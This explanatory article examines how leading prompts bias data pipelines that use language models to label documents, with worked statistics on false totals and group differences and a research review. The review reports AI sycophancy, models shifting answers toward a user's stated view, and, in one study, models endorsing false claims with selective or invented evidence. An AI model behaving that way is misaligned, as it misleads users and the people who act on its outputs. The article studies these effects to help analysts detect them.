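# How leading prompts bias data pipelines built on large language models

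## What a leading prompt is and where it enters a data pipeline

A leading prompt is an instruction to a large language model whose wording favours one answer without adding evidence for it. Large language models are the programs behind services such as ChatGPT. They take a prompt, which is text that a person gives them, and estimate what text is likely to come next. Lawyers call a question leading when it suggests its own answer, and US courts generally stop them from putting such questions to their own witnesses. Pollsters have worried about leading questions for decades. The problem matters again because companies, universities and government offices now use language models to turn large numbers of documents into data, which people then count and act on.

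Suppose a public funder has short descriptions of the 10,000 projects it pays for and wants to know which are climate projects. Nobody has time to read them all, so an analyst writes one prompt, "Is this a climate project? Answer yes or no and give a short reason", and a script sends it to a model once with each description. The script produces a table of project numbers, answers and reasons. A manager who never saw the prompt then moves every "yes" project into a new climate budget.

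This is a small data pipeline, a sequence of automated steps in which a model's outputs become the data for a later count, test or decision. Each "yes" or "no" in the table is a label, the category that a model or person assigns to one record.

### Where wording gets in

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes the researcher's version of this pipeline. The researcher starts with a research question, writes a codebook (rules for each category) and then a prompt, runs the prompt on every row of the data, and does the statistics. The funder's version is the same except that it ends in a decision.

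An analyst's choice of question can bias the result even before they choose the wording. If they ask only whether each project is about climate, a groundwater study with one sentence on drought can be labeled a climate project but not a water project. Asking what each project is mainly about would make climate one of several possible answers.

Next, someone has to define "climate project" or leave it undefined. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, describe three levels of definition that an analyst can give the model: the bare label, a dictionary entry, or a stipulative definition, which an expert writes for the task to specify what the category includes and excludes. The funder's prompt has only the bare label.

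The answer format affects how much a leading prompt can bias the results. Free text is awkward to count, so Fang and colleagues recommend forcing the model to return a fixed field, such as a whole number from 0 to 2. The funder's field allows only "yes" or "no", with no option for "partly" or "the description is too short to tell". The model therefore has to choose "yes" or "no" for every borderline project, and any lean in the wording influences that choice. A script that keeps only the first word of each reply will also turn "Yes, but only marginally" into "yes".

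Running the model adds no new wording to the prompt. Fang and colleagues advise setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero so that repeated runs give the same output. This is good practice, but it also makes the effect of a leading prompt repeatable.

The last two steps, counting and deciding, introduce words the model never saw. Somebody labels the column "Climate projects". The manager reads that label as the answer to their own question, probably whether climate is the main point of the project, even if the model was asked a different question.

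### One question, six leading versions

Saying that a prompt leans requires something for it to lean away from. That is the neutral baseline: the same question without the favoured answer. It is harder to write than one might expect. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, point out that a yes/no question has to name one of its two options, so no neutral yes/no version exists. They use a multiple-choice question about the same text as their reference. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives pollsters similar advice: offer people a choice between alternative statements, since some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. So the funder's original prompt was already leaning a little. A fair baseline would be:

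> Which fits this project better? (A) Its main purpose is to study, reduce or adapt to climate change. (B) Its main purpose is something else.

The order of options can also matter, so the analyst should swap A and B for a random half of the records. The question can become leading in the following six ways.

| Kind of leading | Example |
|---|---|
| Naming one option | "This is a climate project, correct?" |
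| Presupposing the answer | "Is the project's climate work its main purpose?" |
| Stating the user's opinion | "I'm certain this is a climate project. Which fits better, A or B?" |
| Setting a low threshold | "Does this project relate at all to climate change?" |
| Leaving the key term undefined | "Is this a climate project or some other kind of project?" |
| Asking only for supporting evidence | "List the evidence that this is a climate project, then choose A or B." |

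Naming one option in a prompt changes the model's task from choosing to confirming. The analyst can reverse the question, as Kim and colleagues do with theirs: "This is not a climate project, correct?" Now "yes" means the opposite. A model that tended to agree would put the same project in either category, depending on which version the analyst typed.

A presupposition is a claim that a question takes for granted. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) is "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?", which takes for granted that somebody stole the tarts. So does the denial, "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts". Presuppositions are an effective way to lead because they remain in place whether the sentence is a question or a denial. "Is the project's climate work its main purpose?" leaves open only how important the climate work is, so even a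 "no" concedes that there is some. A person in conversation can object by answering "What climate work?", but a model restricted to one word cannot. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) grades such questions by strength, from a tentative hint of belief to wording that treats the claim as settled and typically mentions evidence for it.

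Stating an opinion in a prompt gives the model information about the person asking but none about the project. The risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to move toward the view its user has expressed, whether or not that view is right. *SWAY* (2026) builds such prompts by placing one sentence of opinion between the material and the answer instruction. The sentence comes in matched versions that point in opposite directions, and its strength ranges from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". Hardly anyone would put "I'm certain" into a prompt meant for 10,000 records, but "We are compiling our climate portfolio" is much easier to write and also hints at the user's view.

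The low threshold works differently, because it changes what counts as a correct answer. Grammarphobia (2015), citing the Oxford English Dictionary, reports that "at all" in questions means something like "in the least" or "to any extent". *Negative Polarity Items in Questions* (van Rooy) reviews an account on which a related word, "any", widens the range of cases under consideration. A bridge repair whose description mentions flooding once belongs in B under the baseline, but "at all" makes a "yes" defensible. The model has then arguably made no mistake, and the mistake is leaving "at all" out of the column heading.

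An undefined key term favours no answer by itself, but it counts as a kind of leading because it removes a safeguard against the other kinds. If the prompt has no rule about flood defences, a hint of opinion or a low threshold can determine how the model labels every flood-defence project. Human coders tend to expose this problem early by asking questions. Halterman and Keith give "Do labor strikes count?" as a typical one from a study of protests. A language model can "fail silently", in their phrase, by returning plausible labels for a category that nobody has defined. A prompt can also combine an undefined term with a low threshold. In the US government's review of humanities grants, the prompt asked whether each project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as Fortune (2026) reported. It left the term undefined, according to the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs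 who sued.

Asking only for supporting evidence changes what the model writes before it gives the label. The top two steps of the scale that Sathyanathan and colleagues use both do this. The second-highest requests an article supporting the claim, and the highest demands one with citations. In the funder's table, this would affect the reason column as well as the label, filling it with points in favour. Asking for evidence on both sides removes the slant and takes only a few more words.

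A prompt can also lead less obviously by singling out one true detail, as in "Given that the project measures river temperatures, is it a climate project?" The detail was already in the description, so the prompt adds no evidence and only draws the model's attention to that detail. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompts with a leading question, prompts that attach a one-sided rationale to a neutral question, and prompts with both faults. The river example has both, so an analyst who fixed only the question would leave the one-sided rationale in place.

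### Fragile prompts and narrow definitions

Leading differs from prompt sensitivity, though people often confuse the two. Prompt sensitivity is any variation in output that rewording causes, whether or not it favours one answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a paper on medical uses of language models, makes a similar distinction. It examines rewording that preserves the meaning and should leave the output unchanged but doesn't, rather than prompts with a positive or negative slant. If the analyst replaces "project" with "grant" and 300 labels flip, about half in each direction, the prompt is fragile but there is no sign that it leads. The total barely changes, though individual projects may end up in the wrong budget. If nearly all 300 flip from "no" to "yes", the new wording pushes labels towards "yes", and the analyst should find out why, however innocent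 the new word looks.

Kim and colleagues use "framing" only for the way a question is phrased, and "framing effect" for the change in answers that results when the facts stay fixed. A prompt can therefore also be leading without changing the model's answers. A reader can find the slant in the prompt itself, but has to compare the answers with the baseline to find the effect.

A legitimate definition can easily be mistaken for a leading prompt. Suppose the analyst writes, "Count a project only if it spends most of its budget on cutting emissions or adapting to climate change." This prompt isn't biased, because it explicitly narrows the question. But the number of "yes" labels will probably fall, perhaps by a lot, and somebody who wanted a big climate portfolio will call the prompt biased.

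Stipulative definitions are normal in research on protests, and they differ between codebooks. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, requires at least three people who take part in person and are not violent themselves. Halterman and Keith compare this definition with those in three other codebooks and find that they disagree. ACLED leaves out labour strikes, for example, while the codebook of a research programme called ACE includes them. The correct label for a sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows also depends on the codebook. None of the codebooks is more accurate than the rest, because they serve different purposes.

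A workable test is whether a second person, who doesn't know which answer the analyst hopes for, could apply the same words to a description and defend the resulting label. "Most of its budget" passes if the descriptions include budgets. "I'm certain this is a climate project" fails because it contains no criterion to apply. A prompt can pass and still push every doubtful case the same way. In one sample prompt for scoring how specific students' goals are, Fang and colleagues tell the model to score unclear goals "on the lower end". This is an openly stated rule that anyone could follow, and it does no harm as long as readers of the scores know about it. "At all" could pass on the same terms, under a column headed "Any link to climate, however slight". The test can't detect when an analyst has chosen a perfectly clear definition because of the count it will produce.

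### On purpose and by accident

Motives may matter less than one would think, because the definition of "LLM hacking" in *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) does not depend on intent. The term refers to wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, not to breaking into computers. If φ is one such set of choices, θ̂(φ) is the result it gives and θ* is the truth, then LLM hacking occurs whenever θ̂(φ) ≠ θ*.

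Honest and dishonest analysts choose φ, the prompt and settings, differently. For an honest analyst, the risk is the probability that a φ picked at random from all the reasonable options leads to a wrong conclusion. Some of those options are default settings that the analyst may not know exist. A dishonest analyst needs only one reasonable-looking φ that gives the wrong answer they want, and can keep trying until they find it. A wrong conclusion is much more likely when someone searches for it than when φ is picked at random, so a respectable-looking prompt is weak evidence of good faith.

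A lot of real behaviour probably falls between deliberate manipulation and accident. Suppose a funder's analyst runs a first prompt, gets 400 climate projects, thinks that can't be right, and loosens the wording. The next run gives 2,100. The analyst hasn't lied, but stops editing because that number sounds about right. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, call the systematic version PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", and they think researchers may adjust prompts to confirm a hypothesis without realising it. The resulting table looks the same whether or not the bias was deliberate. Only a record of the discarded prompts would show what happened, and an analyst who sees the loosening as ordinary debugging has little reason to keep one.

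### Why a pipeline is worse than a chat

In a chat, one person reads one answer directly below the question that produced it, so they can notice the slant and ask again. Other people with similar questions will phrase them differently, so any errors the wording causes will at least vary from user to user.

The pipeline has neither protection. Halterman and Keith write the estimate that a simple pipeline produces, the share of documents with a "yes" label, as

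share = (1/N) × Σ f(C, Xᵢ)

where N is the number of documents, Xᵢ is document number i, C is the definition in the prompt, and f is the model's label, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". X changes from one term of the sum to the next. C does not. If the model misreads one description too generously and another too strictly, the two errors cancel in the total. A lean in the shared wording pushes all 10,000 terms in the same direction, so it does not average out, and a longer list of projects only gives a steadier wrong number.

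The people who use that number also have less information than a chat user does. Pew Research Center publishes the exact wording and order of its questions with every survey report, so readers can check whether a question was loaded. The funder's table contains only a project number, an answer and a reason. A manager who reads "Yes. The project reduces flood risk, which climate change is increasing" cannot tell whether the prompt asked the model to judge the project's main purpose or to find any link to climate change.

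## Why wording shifts answers and how the shift reaches a result

The description of a bridge repair stays the same whether the prompt asks about its main purpose or about any link to climate "at all". The label can change anyway because the model has a single input. It processes the prompt and the description as one stretch of text and computes from all of it a probability for each possible next word. Fang and colleagues compare this to a very large logistic regression. If the answer field allows only "yes" and "no", their formula reduces to

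P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is a score that depends on the whole text. Suppose a leading phrase adds 2 to s. A project that stood at 50% goes to 88%, while one that stood at 1% only reaches 7%. With the temperature at zero the model returns whichever answer is likelier, so the phrase flips projects that started between about 12% and 50% and leaves the rest alone. Leading wording therefore does most of its work on borderline records.

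This doesn't explain why the phrase adds anything to the score. There are at least five candidate explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should shift the answer | What should weaken the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded agreement with users | A view that the user states or implies | Attributing the view to someone else |
| The model treats claims in the prompt as evidence | A claim from anyone | Making the source look unreliable |
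| The model infers what the user wants | Hints about the user's purpose, even without a claim | Signs that the user wants an objective answer |
| The wording changes the task | A presupposition, or a prompt that names one answer | Naming the alternatives equally |
| The model follows the instruction | A change in what the words literally ask for | Restating the intended criterion |

### Training that rewards agreement

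Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a second model (the preference or reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chat model should learn to agree.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for that preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset released by Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more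 likely to be chosen. They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored below it almost half the time.

Even in that early work RLHF could not be the whole story, because the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

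Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes matters worse. Let p be the probability that the model agrees with a false belief in the prompt before RLHF. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability grows in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. It follows that

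odds of agreeing after = odds of agreeing before × (m₁ / m₀)

where the odds are p/(1 − p), and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement increases only if m₁ is larger than m₀. A model that was already sure of the right answer, with p close to zero, barely moves.

To measure how often rewards favour agreement, the three researchers had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, so the same training pressure can increase or reduce sycophancy.

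The newest evidence further weakens the simple version of this explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers in three preference datasets were. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. One exception was invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on answers and the gap was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim, the gap was −2.3 points in a dataset with raters from five countries. Whether training on feedback makes a model flatter users seems to depend a good deal on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging.

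### The prompt as evidence

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. Models followed the claim far more often when it came from an expert, reference work or lookup tool than when it came from the user. If they had simply learned to please users, the user's claims should have had more effect. Models also followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy rose. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

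The researchers conclude that this kind of sycophancy occurs because models give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim during in-context updating, the generally useful process of revising an answer in light of new information. But who makes the claim also matters, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

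In another experiment, they told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is decent evidence against the idea that the model tailors each answer to please its reader. It is weaker evidence against the training explanation, because a habit formed under human raters could easily persist when none is present. The training and updating explanations may both be right, since training could have taught the model to give a user's claim too much weight when it updates on it.

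Experiments on the insides of models give a mixed answer about whether deferring to users and learning from sources are the same thing. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small open models, choosing weights that supported sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell, but the models also accepted fewer good corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. (Repeating the original selection on fresh examples gave 70–85% overlap.)

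Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, emphasise the differences between what happens inside a model when it agrees with a source and when it agrees with a user. They compared a wrong answer from a "verified source" with the same wrong answer from a user claiming expertise, and estimated the pattern of internal activity that went with each. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points and with the wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. The two patterns were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern cut agreement with the user by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did.

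I wouldn't favor either paper, since both sets of results fit a model that responds to any endorsement and, to a smaller degree, to who gives it. An analyst who deletes "I'm certain" from a prompt therefore hasn't removed the influence of "our experts have verified that most of these are climate projects".

### What the user seems to want

A prompt can reveal what its writer wants without making any claim. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe what the writer of a message probably wanted. When the message asked for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". For trivia questions, many of which included a suggested answer, "seeking confirmation" was among the most common.

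The researchers found directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to these assumptions, and strengthened or weakened them while the model wrote. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made the replies more validating. But the effects were small and noisy on factual questions and on questions about cancer that contained false presuppositions. Labelling 10,000 project descriptions is much more like answering factual questions than giving personal advice, so the evidence for this explanation is weakest on the kind of task a data pipeline performs.

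This explanation may fit prompts that ask only for supporting evidence better. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two models had endorsed false claims, along with the reasoning the models wrote first. In 43% of cases, the reasoning left out contrary evidence, selected favourable evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% of the failures involved invented evidence, almost all of it in reply to requests for an article supporting the claim. The researchers suspect that models treat agreement as the outcome the user wants. It is equally plausible that the models were following instructions to write a one-sided article.

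### A different task

Labels can also change when the prompt states no opinion and doesn't hint at a preferred answer. Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, describe three ways this can happen. A prompt can activate a frame, which directs the model toward one particular relation. It can also change which evidence stands out (salience) or what kind of problem the task appears to be (construal).

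They tested frames by giving three small models pairs of sentences and asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs and the permitted labels stayed fixed while the prompt emphasised one relation. Qwen3-4B found 81% of the contradictions with a neutral prompt and 97% with a prompt about contradiction. With a prompt about uncertainty, it correctly labelled 97% of the "neither" pairs, up from 89%, but found 54% of the contradictions.

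Salience produced a similar trade-off. When Mistral-7B checked claims against evidence, a prompt that emphasised refutation raised the share of false claims it caught from 11% to 30%, but the share of true claims it recognised fell from 71% to 38%. Changes of construal had weaker and less consistent effects, and with one frame, Mistral-7B found slightly less implication when told to look for it. These models have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, so the experiments show that such shifts can happen but provide little evidence about their size in current frontier models.

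But a model that reports more contradictions after a prompt about contradictions may just be following instructions. Kim, Choi and colleagues kept the meaning of the labels fixed, so most of the extra "neither" labels that Qwen3-4B gave under the uncertainty prompt were mistakes by the dataset's own standard. "At all", by contrast, changes the funder's question. Giving both wordings to careful human coders is a good way to check whether a new wording changes the question. If the coders' labels shift as much as the model's, it does, but if they hardly shift, the model is reacting to something besides the instruction.

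### When moving toward the user is reasonable

None of this means that a model should ignore what people tell it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives an ideal to compare with:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of hearing the claim if it is true / chance of hearing it if it is false)

Suppose 10% of projects are climate projects, and a colleague who has read a project's file says it is one. If she says this about 90% of climate projects and 10% of the others, she is 9 times as likely to say it about a climate project as about any other. Her statement therefore raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, and the probability from 10% to 50%. A model would be right to move a long way toward her view.

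In a pipeline, the same words carry much less information. An analyst who puts "I'm certain this is a climate project" into the shared prompt attaches it to all 10,000 descriptions, whatever they contain. The sentence is equally likely to appear with climate projects and with everything else, so the ratio is 1 and the sentence should not change the answer for one record relative to another. A shared sentence can still carry information about the whole batch, for example that it came from a climate fund. The model receives one record at a time, so it cannot detect that the sentence is shared, and the sentence looks like a judgement about that record. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that an update should be judged by the support available when the model answered. By that standard, the model's update may be reasonable, and the mistake is the analyst's for putting the sentence in the shared prompt.

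Making models more resistant to suggestions can also make them reject correct ones. In the same researchers' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also accepted only 27% of suggestions from trustworthy sources, against 98% for Sonnet, and half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports a similar problem with presuppositions. Methods that made models better at rejecting false presuppositions consistently made them worse at answering questions whose presuppositions were true, mainly because the models rejected whatever they could not verify.

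Shifting an answer toward the user's view can make it more accurate by luck. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule. Sycophancy usually brought a model's probability closer to the correct one when the model had updated too little on the evidence, but added to the error when it had updated too much.

People who read the output can also mistake it for stronger evidence than it is. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers someone who tells a chatbot their hypothesis, receives examples chosen to fit it, and treats those examples as independent evidence. This reasoning is circular, and it misleads even a perfectly rational person who does not know how the examples arose. The funder's manager is in much the same position, because a table full of "yes" labels looks like independent evidence of a large climate portfolio, although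 the prompt may have been written on the assumption that there was one.

### From shifted labels to a wrong total

How wrong the total becomes depends on two properties of the labels. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model labels as such, here the real climate projects that get a "yes". Specificity is the share of non-cases that it labels as such, here the other projects that get a "no". Then

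observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the correct "yes" labels and the second counts the false ones. The error rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. None of the explanations above predicts how far a given phrase will move either number in practice.

Suppose 1,000 of the funder's 10,000 projects are really climate projects. The neutral prompt has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The leading prompt raises sensitivity to 0.98 and lowers specificity to 0.80.

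| | Neutral prompt | Leading prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" among 1,000 climate projects | 900 | 980 |
| "Yes" among 9,000 other projects | 450 | 1,800 |
| Observed rate | 13.5% | 27.8% |
| Share of "yes" labels that are right | 67% | 35% |

The leading prompt finds 80 more real climate projects than the neutral prompt but also adds 1,350 false ones. Most of the added error occurs because climate projects are rare, so even a modest loss of specificity applies to a very large number of other projects. The neutral prompt also overstates the total for this reason, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of wording, but its total should not be treated as the true count.

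An analyst could easily miss this when testing the prompt. If they check only how many known climate projects it catches, the leading version looks better, 98% to 90%. Fang and colleagues recommend a test sample with a balance of categories, which is sensible for seeing how the model handles each one but would also hide the problem. In a sample that is half climate projects, 83% of the leading prompt's "yes" labels would be right, compared with 35% in the full batch.

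### False differences between groups

One might hope that comparisons are safer than totals, because the same prompt inflates both sides. This is partly true. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in two groups, then

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The multiplier is 0.85 for the neutral prompt and 0.78 for the leading one. A real gap of 10 points would shrink to 8.5 or 7.8 points, and a gap of zero would stay at zero.

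The trouble starts when the errors differ between groups. Suppose the funder compares coastal and inland projects. The true rate is 10% in both and sensitivity is 0.90 in both. Coastal descriptions mention flooding and storms more often, however, so the prompt produces more false "yes" labels there. Specificity is 0.95 inland and 0.90 on the coast:

- Inland: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5%
- Coast: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 18%

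The funder would report that coastal projects are a third more likely to be about climate, when there is no real difference. With 5,000 projects in each group, the gap is about six times its standard error, so it would be highly significant in a standard test.

Regression has the same weakness. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, adding one point to every score left the estimated slope at 0.49, while random noise in the scores reduced it to 0.29. But "yes" and "no" labels can't all be wrong by the same amount, because mislabeling a real "yes" lowers the value and mislabeling a real "no" raises it.

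### Trying prompts until one works

The analyst may also run several prompts and keep one. Researchers often call a result significant if data with no real effect would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. One test then has a 5% chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Ten prompts run on the same project descriptions are not independent tests. They share the same records, and usually the same model, so if one prompt mislabels a project, the next is likely to mislabel it too. If all ten prompts produced identical labels, they would amount to one test, and the chance of at least one false positive would stay at 5%. However much the labels overlap, that chance can't exceed 50%, the sum of the ten separate chances. For rewordings of one question, it would typically fall between 5% and 40%, depending on how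 much their labels disagree.

Those limits depend on each test having the stated 5% error rate and on the analyst writing all ten prompts before seeing any results. In the coastal example, the error rate is far higher than 5%, because unequal specificity makes a false positive almost certain on the first try. An analyst who loosens the wording after seeing each count is also pushing the result toward a particular answer, and can reach it in far fewer than ten attempts.

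Choosing among prompts can make the chosen prompt look more accurate than it is, as well as exaggerate the finding. Suppose ten prompts are all 90% accurate, and the analyst scores each on its own random sample of 200 human-labelled records. The scores will differ by chance, and on average the best of the ten will be about 93%. Fang and colleagues call this the winner's curse. It affects even analysts who have no preferred answer and only want the most accurate prompt, if they report the winning score as that prompt's accuracy.

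## Experiments on how wording changes single answers

The 15-point drop in specificity from the funder's leading prompt was an invented figure, used to illustrate the arithmetic. Real figures have to come from experiments. In the basic design, researchers keep a text fixed, ask a model about it in two or more ways and compare the answers. Since only the wording differs, any change beyond the model's random variation between runs must be due to the wording. Researchers cannot tell from this design how much the same wording would change the labels on someone else's documents.

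Four studies from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the kinds of leading prompts in the funder's list. Their results look contradictory at first, because naming an answer makes models more likely to give it in one study but seems to make them less likely to in another.

### Naming one answer

Kim and colleagues built FramingQA from 756 situations, or contexts: 294 in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 household tasks for a simulated robot. Specialists in each field set the correct answers. One legal context is a message from someone who wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed. The correct category is "courts", but "consumer" is a tempting wrong answer.

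In the multiple-choice version, a model had to pick one of four options. The neutral wording asked which of the four applied, while the leading wordings favoured one of them, for example by asking "Is this a consumer question?" The nine models were all open, meaning anyone can download them, and had at most 70 billion parameters. They got 55–62% right with neutral wording, 70–90% when the wording favoured the right answer, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Judging by these ranges, misleading wording appears to do little harm.

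That last figure averages over prompts with a leading question, prompts with a one-sided premise (such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the closed shop) and prompts with both. The effect is much larger when the question names an option and there is no premise. The table gives the share of correct answers for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option | Gap in points |
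|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 60 |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 34 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 80% | 44% | 36 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 6 |

The larger model in each family follows the named option less, whether that option is right or wrong, and Llama 3.1 70B hardly follows it at all. The 60-point gaps occur in small models, which an analyst with 10,000 records might choose because they are cheap.

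Kim and colleagues also conclude that a leading question lowers accuracy more than a leading premise. When the question named a wrong option, adding a premise that supported that option changed accuracy little, from 28–61% to 35–59%. When only the premise was misleading, accuracy was 67–85%.

That last range is higher than the 55–62% that the models scored with neutral wording, which is odd because a misleading premise should not make anyone more accurate. The question templates probably explain the difference. The template for the premise-only question, which Kim and colleagues describe as neutral, has the form "Is this A based on B?", where A is the correct option and B is a premise for a wrong one. If the multiple-choice prompts followed that template, the question suggested the right answer while the premise suggested a wrong one. The experiment would then show that naming an option influences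 models more than a contrary premise does, but not how much a premise influences them by itself. It would therefore not be evidence that one-sided background is safe.

The effect was much smaller in the robot tasks, where GPT-4.1 mini did the planning. The instruction to put a candle and other items on a table came with either a fitting purpose (decorating the room) or a clashing one (clearing the table). The robot completed 55% of its subtasks with fitting purposes, 52% with clashing ones and 56% with none. Tasks without constraints on place or order showed essentially no gap.

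In the yes/no version of FramingQA, each context has about 63 differently worded questions. No model answered all of them correctly for any context, though average accuracy was 52–61%. In the multiple-choice version, with about 33 questions per context, models got everything right on 1–35% of contexts. This scoring is harsh, since a model that was right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 63 yes/no questions right on only about 4% of contexts.

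However, models got whole contexts right far more often than they would if errors were independent, so the mistakes must cluster in particular contexts. This fits the earlier point that leading wording mostly flips borderline records. For an analyst who runs one prompt, the average score is a better guide to the error rate than the strict score, which is the share of records that every tested wording would get right.

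In the yes/no version, most models were more accurate when the correct answer was "yes" than when it was "no", which suggests a bias towards "yes". Survey researchers call a similar tendency in people to agree acquiescence bias, with one estimate of its size at around 10%.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for the same tendency and reported the reverse. Braun gave five models, including GPT-4o, 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The baseline offered two named answers, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether the model disagreed. A model with acquiescence bias should answer "yes" more often than it chose the first named answer. In English, all five answered "yes" less often. On the plain yes/no question, they answered "no" 31% to 203% more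 often than they had chosen the second named answer. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent direction.

Most of the English shift comes from a single task, in which models had to decide whether each of 1,246 contract clauses capped liability. Exactly half (623) did. The two named answers were "Cap" and "Uncapped", and "Uncapped" is a strange description of a clause that has nothing to do with liability. GPT-4o chose "Cap" 1,226 times, but when asked whether the clause specified a cap, yes or no, it said "yes" 214 times. The named-answer baseline was therefore further from the true count than the supposedly biased yes/no version, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52% to 66% with the yes/no question. Without this task, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" more often in English than they had chosen the first option, while the three smaller models still said it less often.

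Braun's other main evidence for a general bias towards "no" is that the answer also became more common when the prompt asked "Do you disagree?" But Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times each model had chosen the second option. Answering "no" to this question means that the first option is right, so a consistent model would say "no" as often as it had chosen the first option. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in English but said "no" 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than they had chosen the first option. The models therefore moved away from the first option under both kinds of question, perhaps because the baseline had pushed them towards it. Braun's data show convincingly that changing the format changes the answers, but they are weak evidence of a general bias towards "no".

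### Asking for confirmation

People who want a "yes" often add a small word at the end of the sentence. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested two such words on 106 models, using 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about each option separately, so that any preference for one option would cancel out, and told the models to reply with only "Yes" or "No". The table shows how often they said "yes" on average.

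| Wording | Neutral question | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

In every row, the hesitant user gets more agreement than the confident one. The gap between "maybe?" and "right?" averages 21 to 30 points and appears in nearly every model. This is surprising because *SWAY* and a study by Dubois and colleagues (2026) both found that sycophancy grows with the user's stated conviction. Part of the gap may arise because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can be read as a question about whether Luna *might* be better, and a model can say "yes" to that for both names without contradicting itself. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" is harder to read that way, and its gap is smaller but still 21 points.

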